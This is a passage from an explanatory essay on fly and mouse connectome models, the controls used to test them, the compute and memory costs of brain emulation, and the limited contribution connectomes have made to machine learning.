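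The third reviewer raised the most difficult problem. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was absurd, but if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, they could not have discovered such a problem from realistic walking and would have needed to compare networks.

### FlyGM and its rewired control

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made such a comparison. Their controller, FlyGM, is an artificial network with the wiring of FlyWire. Each neuron holds a list of 32 numbers, *h*, in place of a voltage, and updates it in two steps:

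m<sub>v</sub> = Σ<sub>u</sub> W<sub>vu</sub> h<sub>u</sub>

h<sub>v</sub> ← f(m<sub>v</sub>, η<sub>v</sub>)

In the first step, neuron *v* sums the states of its input neurons, weighted by the entries of the wiring matrix *W*. In the second, a small network *f*, shared by all neurons, calculates the new state with the help of η<sub>v</sub>, a set of numbers specific to that neuron. Training leaves the wiring fixed and sets *f*, every η<sub>v</sub>, an encoder for the senses and a decoder for the muscles. Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to copy an existing controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It learned to walk, turn and fly.

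FlyGM differs greatly from a real fly's biology. The encoder compresses 1,253 measurements into one summary and sends it to every sensory neuron, so a smell neuron receives the same information as a touch neuron. The model also treats glutamate as excitatory, unlike the model by Shiu and colleagues. FlyGM is therefore poor evidence about how flies walk, but it can test whether a fly's connectome is a good layout for a network that engineers intend to train.

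The table gives the fly's heading error in degrees when it walks straight at 2 centimetres per second and when it makes the sharpest turn in the comparison.

| Network | Straight | Sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired control, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Standard network with no connectome | 6.76 | 13.90 |

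Jin and colleagues compare 8.29 degrees with 13.55, but the two networks differ in more than wiring, because the rewired control has no synapse counts or signs. When all connections are set equal in both networks, the gap on the sharpest turn shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. The counts and signs account for the rest of the gap, and they might have helped a rewired network too. On the straight walk they make no difference, and the real wiring keeps a lead of about 3 degrees.

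This is decent evidence that the choice of partners helped on this task, though a rewired control with counts and signs would make it stronger. The real wiring also lost its lead on the sharpest turn when it had no synapse counts, signs or numbers specific to each neuron. Its error there was 13.23, about the same as that of the rewired control, which still had its neuron-specific numbers.

### Three ways to compare wirings

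Jin and colleagues trained each network separately. Many other studies adjust the unmeasured physiology until the real wiring works, then give the same settings to the shuffled networks. Liu calls that procedure P1. In P2, each wiring gets its own best settings. P3 does the same but allows only settings consistent with independent measurements of real animals.

Suppose there are four possible settings, and a real and a shuffled network score as follows on a memory test:

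| Setting | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both networks average 0.75, so neither wiring is better overall. Under P1, a modeller might keep only the settings where the real wiring scores at least 0.8. That leaves A and B, where the real wiring averages 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.65. The real wiring appears to be better by 0.20, but only because of how the modeller chose the settings. Under P2, the best score is 0.9 for both. If recordings from real flies rule out A and B, then under P3 the real wiring scores 0.7 and the shuffled wiring 0.9.

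Liu derives a formula for the size of this bias when the two wirings are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two networks' scores, and λ depends on how selective the modeller is. λ is 0.80 if half of the settings pass and 1.75 if only a tenth do. With a spread of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the real wiring gains a false advantage of 0.04 if half pass and 0.09 if a tenth do. A P1 comparison is therefore more misleading when a model is harder to get working, because fewer settings pass.

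To measure the bias in practice, Liu took pairs of shuffled networks and labelled one of each pair "real". Under P1, the labelled network outperformed the other by about 0.02 in a model of the mushroom body, and by 0.09 or 0.18 in a model of the fly's compass, depending on the type of shuffle.

Liu tested the visual network by Lappalainen and colleagues by rotating its connections 180 degrees. The rotated circuit performs almost as well as the original if its output is also rotated, with an error of 5.36 against 5.25 for the real wiring. But with settings and a decoder tuned on the real wiring, its error was 7.01. A network with the spatial arrangement of its connections scrambled had an error of 5.74, and reporting no motion at all would have given 5.77. P1 therefore ranked a circuit nearly as good as the original below a damaged one. Retraining for 20,000 steps from the original settings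 did not correct the order.

### Which claims survived

Liu applied the protocols to several claims about fly circuits. The numbers are the margins by which the real wiring outscored the altered wiring.

| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improve learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The compass needs its own wiring to remember a heading | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no data |
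| The Kenyon cells' output wiring improves memory for smells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The dopamine result is the most secure. Different dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, and they reach different output neurons of the mushroom body. When Liu mixed the two pathways, the model retained less about 60 smells it had learned in sequence. The mixed version did not do better at any setting in the search.

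To test the compass, Liu gave the model a heading, turned off the visual cue and checked whether a bump of activity stayed in the right place on a ring of neurons. The real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of 400 combinations of settings, and fully rewired versions never did. No independent measurements restrict the settings in this circuit, so P3 wasn't possible. Liu varied only a few settings that apply to whole groups of neurons. Liu cites work in which a shuffled compass could hold a heading, though not on a ring, once each neuron had its own trained settings.

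The claim about Kenyon cells reversed because of one unmeasured quantity. These cells come in three subtypes, and in Liu's model the outputs of a subtype called α′β′ help learning less than average. A modeller who tunes the real wiring until it learns will therefore end up with settings in which few α′β′ cells are active. In real flies they are the most excitable subtype. Imaging suggests that a typical smell activates 30 per cent of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7 per cent of the 2,489 γ cells. The α′β′ share of all active cells is then

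275 ÷ (275 + 177 + 174) ≈ 44 per cent

P3 was limited to settings where this share was above 17.7 per cent, the subtype's share of all Kenyon cells, and there the shuffled wiring learned better. When Liu moved the model close to the measured 44 per cent, the real wiring learned adequately in 1 of 120 settings, while the shuffled wiring did so in about a third. Flies do learn smells, so the model must be missing something. P2, the usual remedy in machine learning, had not revealed this problem.

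### A checklist for the next "upload" headline

1. What commands does the brain model send? Controlling each muscle is much harder than choosing between "walk" and "turn". If the body has its own controllers, the builders should show what it does when it receives a random signal or follows a simple script.
2. Which parts did people train or set by hand? A trained decoder can make up for the wrong brain, and a hand-chosen link can supply the right answer.
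3. How does a rewired control perform in the same body? It should keep the synapse counts and signs, and a control that alters one feature at a time is more informative than one that shuffles the whole brain.
4. Who got the tuning? A lead that appears only when the control inherits settings from the real wiring is unconfirmed. This applies equally to connectomes trained on symbolic tasks.
5. Does the behaviour survive a change of conditions? A system that plays one song, or walks the same path with its senses disconnected, has memorised its movements.
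6. Does the activity inside match recordings from living animals? Carboncopies Foundation asks for this both while the fly performs a task and while it does not, and gives the internal compass as one thing to check.
7. Does the model retain anything from the particular animal whose brain the researchers scanned, such as a memory it formed beforehand? A model that meets every other test would be a good model of flies in general, but without this it isn't an upload of one.

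## Mammalian brains: learning, missing measurements and computing power

Mice differ from one another much more than flies do, because experience shapes more of the wiring in their cortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles perception and much else. Zanichelli and colleagues add that even genetically identical mice in standard laboratory conditions develop stable differences in anxiety, exploration and sociability. A modeller can match types of neuron between two mice, but not individual neurons. To check a prediction about what a particular mouse has learned, researchers need data from that mouse, collected before the mapping kills it.

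Researchers can't record every neuron in a living mammalian brain, because microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or 1.4 per cent of the mouse's 70 million, and take two readings per second from each. Recording all 70 million at Schons's target rate of 200 readings per second would take 14 billion readings per second, 7,000 times as many as the largest recordings take now. Newer indicators that respond directly to voltage can resolve single spikes in mouse cortex, but so far only in about 300 neurons at once, for about 20 minutes.

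Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone emulating a mouse will have to predict what most of its neurons do from their structure and molecules. They cite some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Researchers could therefore estimate synaptic strength from a good map, but not firing thresholds.

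### A cubic millimetre with wiring and activity

The most ambitious attempt to connect structure and function in a mammal is MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then sliced a cubic millimetre of the same tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. They published the main results in 2025.

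Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the block. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the neurons' axons (output fibres) and established some 500,000 connections to identified cells, about a thousandth of the synapses. Many of the other synapses belong to axons that enter the block from elsewhere in the brain, so anyone simulating the block has to invent much of its input.

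### Models fitted to activity

Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model of mouse visual cortex from activity alone. They trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings, covering about 67,000 neurons in mice that were watching films. The films included *Mad Max*, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The network has four parts:

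1. One part uses the film and the position of the mouse's pupil to work out what reaches the retina.
2. Another encodes the mouse's behaviour, such as its running speed.
3. A core combines the two and keeps track of what happened in recent frames.
4. A readout turns the core's activity into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

Researchers call such a model a digital twin because they can experiment on it in place of the animal. The model predicted how neurons would respond to visual stimuli that were not in its training data. Its simulated neurons also responded most strongly to the same edge orientations and positions in the visual field as the real ones did.

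The network also partly addresses the problem of individual differences. Wang and colleagues trained one core on eight mice, froze it and fitted only the surrounding parts to each new mouse. These networks made better predictions than networks trained from scratch on a single mouse. The visual cortex apparently computes much the same things in different mice, even though the wiring varies.

Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the twin of the MICrONS mouse predicted the locations, cell types and connections of thousands of neurons, as well as neural activity. Researchers checked these anatomical predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse. So a neuron's activity reveals something about its wiring, but the twin does not contain that wiring. Its core is a general-purpose network whose units do not stand for particular neurons, and the recorded neurons appear only as outputs.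 Deleting a neuron from the twin can't show how silencing it would affect the rest, because nothing in the core depends on it. The twin predicts well, but by the definitions used for brain emulation it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

Andreas Tolias, a leader of this work, is now scaling it up. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes his team's models as transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) with about a billion parameters. The team trains them on neural activity, visual input and behaviour together.

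### Models built from wiring

Each simulated neuron in a model built from wiring represents a real kind of cell, so an experimenter can silence it. But nobody has a complete wiring diagram of any piece of cortex large enough to be useful, so the Blue Brain Project, which modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, had to generate one. Its researchers placed cells of 60 shapes at realistic densities, put synapses where the branches of two cells came close together, and then removed synapses until their number matched real tissue. Critics objected that this method produces one of many possible connectomes with the right averages. If the real cortex follows more specific rules about which cells connect, the model misses them.

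Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, relied more on measurements from the circuit they were modelling, a column of mouse visual cortex. They simulated 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones. They based the connections on data from many separate experiments and adjusted them until each layer of the cortex fired as it does in recordings. Other researchers have since confirmed some of the model's predictions about cortical wiring. But a later study found that the model's electrical currents did not match real ones until modellers changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still used a column of 230,000 neurons to illustrate the progress of mouse models.

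The wiring-based models also depend on activity data. MICrONS could let modellers hold the measured wiring fixed and train only the model's other parameters, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly, but proofreaders will first have to proofread much more of the tissue block.

### Digital twins of the human brain

In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

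The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes two kinds of scan that work from outside the skull. Magnetic resonance imaging with a very strong magnet shows activity in millimetre detail by tracking the flow and oxygenation of blood. Magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity millisecond by millisecond. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, nearly as many as the MICrONS researchers recorded individually. At millimetre resolution, magnetic resonance imaging gives a single reading for all of them.

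The team hopes to get around this limit. Its "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model forced to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than the scans do, and will rival recordings from inside the brain. That is hard to believe for single neurons, because an enormous number of firing patterns among 70,000 cells would produce the same reading. It might work at a coarser scale. The team plans to test the model on new conditions and other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. These tests would show how well the model predicts scans, but testing the hypothesis itself would require recordings from inside people's skulls.

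Meta has a project similar to Stanford's. Its *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. Such models could be useful in medicine, although The Transmitter reports doubts about whether Stanford's is feasible and scientifically useful. They do not directly advance emulation, because they include no neurons or synapses.

### The rules by which synapses change

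In most brain models, neurons fire but their activity does not change the connections between them. A brain emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. To emulate learning, a modeller needs update rules, which specify how each synapse changes in response to activity. Researchers know less about slower changes than about faster ones.

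| What changes | Timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's voltage | Milliseconds | Good equations since 1952 |
| Temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse with use | Up to seconds | Simple models fit experiments well |
| Lasting changes in a synapse's strength | Minutes to hours | Rules fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Very little measured synapse by synapse |

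The best-known rule for lasting changes is that a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple versions of the rule fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions fit more experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for a brain's everyday activity.

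Small errors in an update rule can grow quickly. Suppose that firing in the right order strengthens a synapse by 1 per cent and firing in the wrong order weakens it by 1 per cent. After 1,000 events of each kind, the synapse has changed by a factor of

1.01<sup>1000</sup> × 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that a model weakens the synapse by 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent:

1.01<sup>1000</sup> × 0.991<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 2.48

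The synapse in the model ends up 2.7 times too strong after about half an hour at one event per second. Real brains have stabilising mechanisms that would limit the drift, but a modeller would have to measure those as well.

Some drugs can disturb the brain's update rules. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, impair the formation of new memories in people who can still hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might likewise seem fine at first.

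Ideally, an experimenter would examine a synapse, expose it to known activity for hours or days, and examine it again. But mapping every synapse destroys the tissue, so researchers can map each sample only once. They can test living neurons in a dish repeatedly, but under artificial conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues think the field still largely lacks the ability to track the brain's structural changes reliably.

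### What it would cost to measure them

One way around the problem is to use many similar neurons instead of one. Researchers would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a chosen way, preserve them after a set time and image their molecules. Each measurement would show how one type of neuron, in a particular starting state, had responded to that stimulus by that time. Measurements done in bulk would cost roughly $30–100 each. At that price, 1 million would cost about $100 million, including equipment, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

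Nobody knows how many measurements it would take. Consider an experiment with 100 types of neuron, 10 patterns of input, 10 concentrations of one modulating chemical, 10 time points and 10 repeats. It needs

100 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1 million measurements

If two more chemicals affect the result, and each interacts with the others, testing 10 concentrations of each raises the total to 100 million combinations. The mouse has 40 to 45 genes for neuropeptide precursors alone, so researchers could not test every combination and would have to find out which ones matter.

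But researchers might have to do this only once per species, since individuals probably differ less in their update rules than in their wiring. The lower figure is less than most estimates for mapping a mouse brain. A bigger worry is that neurons in a dish may follow different rules from neurons in a brain, and more measurements of the same kind would not fix that. Simulating a synapse's molecules would not require neurons in a dish, but would currently cost at least $20,000 per measurement.

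### Computing power for a fly and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for a moderately detailed emulation. Each neuron has five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Synapses weaken with use and recover over short periods, but the emulation does not include learning. The computer updates everything 10,000 times for each second of brain time.

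The data behind their report put the cost of a neuron at 3.45 million FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second) and the cost of a synapse at 80,000 FLOP/s, or 8 operations per update. For a human brain:

Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million = 0.03 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Synapses account for 98 per cent of it because the brain has about 2,000 of them for every neuron, although simulating a neuron takes 43 times as much computation as simulating a synapse. The same calculation for the fly gives a total about three million times smaller.

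| | Fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 170 trillion |
| FLOP/s for neurons | 4.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 4.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>** | **1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>** |
| Memory for synapses, at 16 bytes each | 0.8 gigabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

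The fly's synapse count includes only those with both ends identified, and adding the rest would roughly double its total. Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion synapses for humans, which would lower the human total by 40 per cent. How much biology an emulation has to include matters far more than either correction. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human emulation ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

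An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s on this kind of work. At that rate, emulating a fly brain would take about 7 per cent of one chip, and emulating a human brain would take about 210,000 chips. Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, would supply about half of what a human emulation needs, or nearly all of it with less precise arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, comparing their estimate with the cluster's theoretical speed of more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The chips reach that speed only when multiplying dense matrices, as AI models do, and the calculations in a brain simulation are too sparse and irregular to run that fast.

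Computing power stopped being an obstacle to emulating the fly brain long ago. In 2004, two decades before FlyWire was finished, Japan's Earth Simulator reached 41 trillion FLOP/s, nine times the fly's total in the table.

### Why memory becomes the limit

Storing and moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. At 16 bytes each, the synapses of a human brain take up 2.7 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 34,000 chips just to store them. A simulation that updates every synapse at every step also has to read all of this 10,000 times per second:

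2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes × 10,000 = 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes per second

Each chip can read about 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so reading the synapses fast enough would take nine million chips, more than 40 times as many as the arithmetic would require. The gap between processing speed and memory speed has been growing for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips has grown 1.4-fold.

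The largest simulation so far ran into the same kind of problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports that it ran 120 times slower than real time, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate, mainly because the processors spent their time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers had extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain and given each neuron only 600 synapses on average. The simulation therefore provides very little evidence about brains, although it is very informative about computers.

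An event-driven simulation avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the computer can jump straight to the current value instead of taking thousands of small steps. One such update costs about 100 operations. If neurons fire once per second on average, each synapse costs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000:

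170 trillion × 100 = 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

Adding the computation for the neurons, which is unchanged, brings the total to about 3.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 44 times less than before. Sending spikes between chips would offset some of this reduction, and the reduction would be smaller for a brain that fires more often.

Event-driven simulation also reduces how often the computer reads each synapse, but every synapse still has to be in memory in case a spike arrives. The arithmetic would now take fewer than 5,000 H100s, while storage would still take 34,000. Using chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, already on sale, would reduce that to about 9,400, though variables for long-term learning might double that number. Schons's own estimate, for a simulation with the simplest neurons, is 20,000 GPUs for a human brain and 20 for a mouse brain.

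AI companies already run clusters of this size, so computing power probably won't be the last requirement to be met for human brain emulation, unless emulation requires much finer biological detail. Forecasters therefore may not get the gradual warning that Sandberg and Bostrom expected if computing power came last.

### Why emulation is a poor guide to AI's computing needs

Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is 14,000 times lower than the figure for a moderately detailed emulation and about 300 times lower than the event-driven version. The estimates are compatible because Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. If only spikes crossing synapses matter, then 170 trillion synapses, each with one spike per second and six operations per spike, need about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which matches his figure. The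 emulation uses the rest to model ion channels, compartments and very fine timing. Thought may depend on only some of this detail, and the remainder may just be how cells happen to work.

A pocket calculator shows how large the difference can be. Suppose engineers simulate the voltage in each of the 1,000 transistors that add two numbers, using 1,000 time steps and 10 operations per transistor per step. The simulation takes ten million operations to do one sum, which an ordinary processor can do in one. Using the simulation to estimate how much computation addition requires would therefore give an answer ten million times too high.

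Carlsmith's lower figure is a better guide, but it assumes that someone has the right software. A single H100 can already reach about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, but it can't run a human-level AI without that software. His figure is also for running a mind, whereas most of the uncertainty in AI forecasts is about creating one. Some forecasters estimate the computation needed to create one by multiplying the brain's computing power by the length of a childhood or a career. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations on Carlsmith's estimate and 10<sup>28</sup> on the emulation estimate. The choice of brain model alone therefore changes the result 10,000-fold, and neither total accounts for any difference in how efficiently machines and people learn.

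AI developers passed the lower of these totals in single training runs several years ago. Measurements of how AI models improve with more training are a more direct guide than any synapse count to what the next model will need.

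## What connectomes have contributed to machine learning and neuromorphic chips

Over the past 80 years, several ideas from neuroscience have improved artificial networks, but none of the important ones came from a connectome. Researchers have recently begun looking for useful ideas in connectomes by training artificial networks that have a fly's wiring, with mixed results.

### What AI took from neuroscience

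Artificial neural networks began as a simplification of real ones. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron in 1943. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, their paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the digital computer. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned by changing the strength of its connections, as today's networks do. Rosenblatt was trying to understand natural intelligence, and *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* notes that he regarded the perceptron as a model of the brain, not a device for recognising patterns.

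Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in the 2010s, have the best-known biological origins. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex respond only to light in one small patch of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this principle in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989.

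But Fukushima also assumed that the cells in a layer are identical copies that respond to different places, whereas the patches that Hubel and Wiesel measured varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. This unrealistic assumption proved very useful because it greatly reduces the number of weights that training has to set. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If the detector had its own weights at each position, training would have to set 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights. With identical copies, it has to set only 25.

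Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a similar history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981 and a better one, based on largely the same experiments, in 1990. In between, they worked out temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that corrects each prediction of reward using the prediction made a moment later. The advance came from analysing the engineering problem rather than from new animal data. Neuroscientists later used the algorithm to explain what dopamine neurons do.

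Neuroscientists have often borrowed ideas from other fields, including information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. Cases where someone derived a new algorithm directly from brain data are hard to find, because researchers need some idea of what to look for.

Apart from the artificial neuron, very little in the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, came from studying the brain. It relates every word in a text to every other by multiplying two sets of activity together, which would be difficult for real neurons, and it has no built-in way to track time. The Transmitter gives the example that ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it uses an outside tool. Researchers found scaling laws, the curves that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data, by training many networks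 and measuring the results.

There is evidence that general neuroscience loosely inspired AI, but none that a lack of wiring diagrams held AI back. Hubel and Wiesel used electrodes, Sutton and Barto used experiments on behaviour, and Fukushima's network appeared six years before the first worm connectome.

### The case for looking again

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that only a machine structured like a brain could do what people want from an intelligent machine, because what they want is so closely tied to human abilities. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries more cargo, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. In this general form, the argument looks much weaker now, because transformers have acquired a great many human abilities, including fluent language, with a structure very unlike a brain's.

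The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* makes a narrower case that is easier to defend, based on the brain's advantages in data efficiency, energy efficiency and flexibility. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence, while large language models train on more than 10 trillion. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single H100 chip draws up to 700.

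It is less clear that a connectome would help close these gaps. If people need less data because they have better learning rules, a wiring diagram won't reveal those rules, since it records the result of learning and not the process. If instead evolution has built useful knowledge into the wiring, a connectome is the right thing to study, and the fly is a good animal to start with because it does so much without learning.

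Even a complete map may be hard to use. OpenAI knows every connection in ChatGPT, but The Transmitter points out that this has not produced any quick or deep understanding of how it works. Some researchers are now applying analysis methods from brain mapping to that problem. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) treats a language model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, as if they were brain regions. It calculates from the weights how strongly each head can influence later ones, then checks which heads tend to be active together. The paper explicitly makes no claim that transformers work like brains.

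### Hashing with a fly's nose

Computer science has already gained one algorithm from the fly's sense of smell. Finding the items most similar to a given one is a common database task, and a quick way to do it is to give every item a short code, or hash, so that similar items get similar codes. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha pointed out that the fly's brain does something like this with smells.

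The fly spreads about 50 types of smell signal over some 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, whereas the usual method compressed each item into fewer numbers. Each Kenyon cell adds up a few inputs, chosen more or less at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active cells, whose firing encodes the smell.

Here is a small version with four smell signals and six Kenyon cells, one for each pair of signals. Smell P has signal strengths (5, 1, 4, 0), smell Q has (5, 2, 3, 0) and smell R has (0, 4, 1, 5). The two most active cells for each smell are in bold.

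| Signals the cell adds up | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **6** | **7** | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | **9** | **8** | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 | **9** |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | **6** |

The fly's method gives P and Q, which are similar, the same code and gives R a completely different one. On standard tests, this method found similar items more accurately than the usual random hashing. Liang and colleagues (2021) later used the same method to learn word representations from text.

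Here an algorithm did come from a fly's circuit, although it has had little influence on large AI systems. It didn't need a connectome, because biologists had already discovered the random wiring by tracing the inputs of a sample of Kenyon cells. Engineers learned that the details of those connections don't matter, which fits what Liu found by shuffling them.

### What is left of the worm in liquid networks

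Researchers at MIT and in Vienna based their "liquid" networks partly on the worm. In these networks, the activity *x* of each unit follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

where τ and *A* are constants and *f* is a positive number that depends on the unit's input. The unit's response time is 1 ÷ (1/τ + f). If τ is one second, a unit with no input (f = 0) takes about a second to respond, and a unit with strong input (f = 4) takes about a fifth of a second. The equation is a simplified description of how synapses act on neurons that do not spike, like most of the worm's.

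In 2020 the group used 19 of these units to steer a car along a road, after a conventional convolutional network had processed the camera images. They arranged the units in four layers, from sensory to motor, as in some of the worm's circuits. Within that plan, they chose the individual connections at random instead of copying them from the worm.

The company Liquid AI grew out of this work. Its LFM2 language models, released in July 2025, consist of ten blocks that combine nearby words and six blocks of ordinary transformer attention. The company chose this mixture through an automated search for designs that run well on phones and laptops, and kept it for the LFM2.5 models of January 2026. The models no longer use the equation above or the worm's four layers. They still let the input adjust how strongly signals pass through the network, but engineers have used that technique since 1997,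 and it did not come from research on worms.

### A fly connectome that learns to add

Neither of these cases shows whether a real connectome, connection by connection, is a good design for an artificial network. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, tested this with tasks that no fly performs. They turned each of the 166,700 neurons in the male fly map into a simple unit and gave each of its 25.6 million connections one trainable weight. At every step the units update their activities, *h*, by the rule

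h ← ½ h + ½ tanh(u + W h)

where *u* is the input, *W* holds the weights and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Training could change the strength and sign of a connection but could not create one where the fly has none. Cho and colleagues discarded the synapse counts and transmitters, so only the choice of partners came from the fly.

The first task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. Of the 5,151 such problems, the network trained on 3,584 and was tested on 792 others. Cho and colleagues put pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set, so the network never trained on the reverse of a test problem.

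The language task used separately trained networks. Each network received two simulated events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, through 2,837 of the neurons that serve those senses in a real fly. It had to match the events to an English description, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Each test item paired two scenes, with the events in opposite orders, with their two descriptions. The network passed only if it scored both correct pairings higher than both incorrect ones. If the four scores were random, this would happen in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 16.7 per cent of the time.

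| Test | Real wiring | Rewired controls |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Language, average over four choices of input and output neurons | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Language, main choice of neurons, against 20 controls | 71.4% | 46.6% (best control 58.9%) |

I doubt the result is luck. The four addition runs with the real wiring scored between 79 and 99 per cent, and the eight runs with rewired networks scored between 64 and 72. The evidence from language is statistically stronger, because the addition test included only three different rewired networks. By chance alone, the real wiring would come first among four wirings a quarter of the time, but among the 21 in the language test only about 5 per cent of the time.

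It is less certain that the result depends on the fly's particular circuits, because the rewiring also removed most reciprocal connections, in which the receiving neuron connects back to the sender. These make up 29.9 per cent of connections in the real connectome but only 0.5 per cent in the controls. Reciprocal connections could be very useful in the language task, where the network has to remember the events while it reads the question. If two neurons pass a signal back and forth and it keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each step, 35 per cent remains after ten steps. Engineers can add reciprocal connections to a random network without using a fly connectome. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve reciprocity as a next step. Until someone runs them, the result can't be attributed to the fly's more detailed organisation.

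Tuning may also have widened the gap. Cho and colleagues settled on their training settings while working with the main choice of input and output neurons. The real wiring led by 26 points with that choice, but by only 12 to 16 points (14 on average) with the three others. The smaller lead is probably a fairer estimate.

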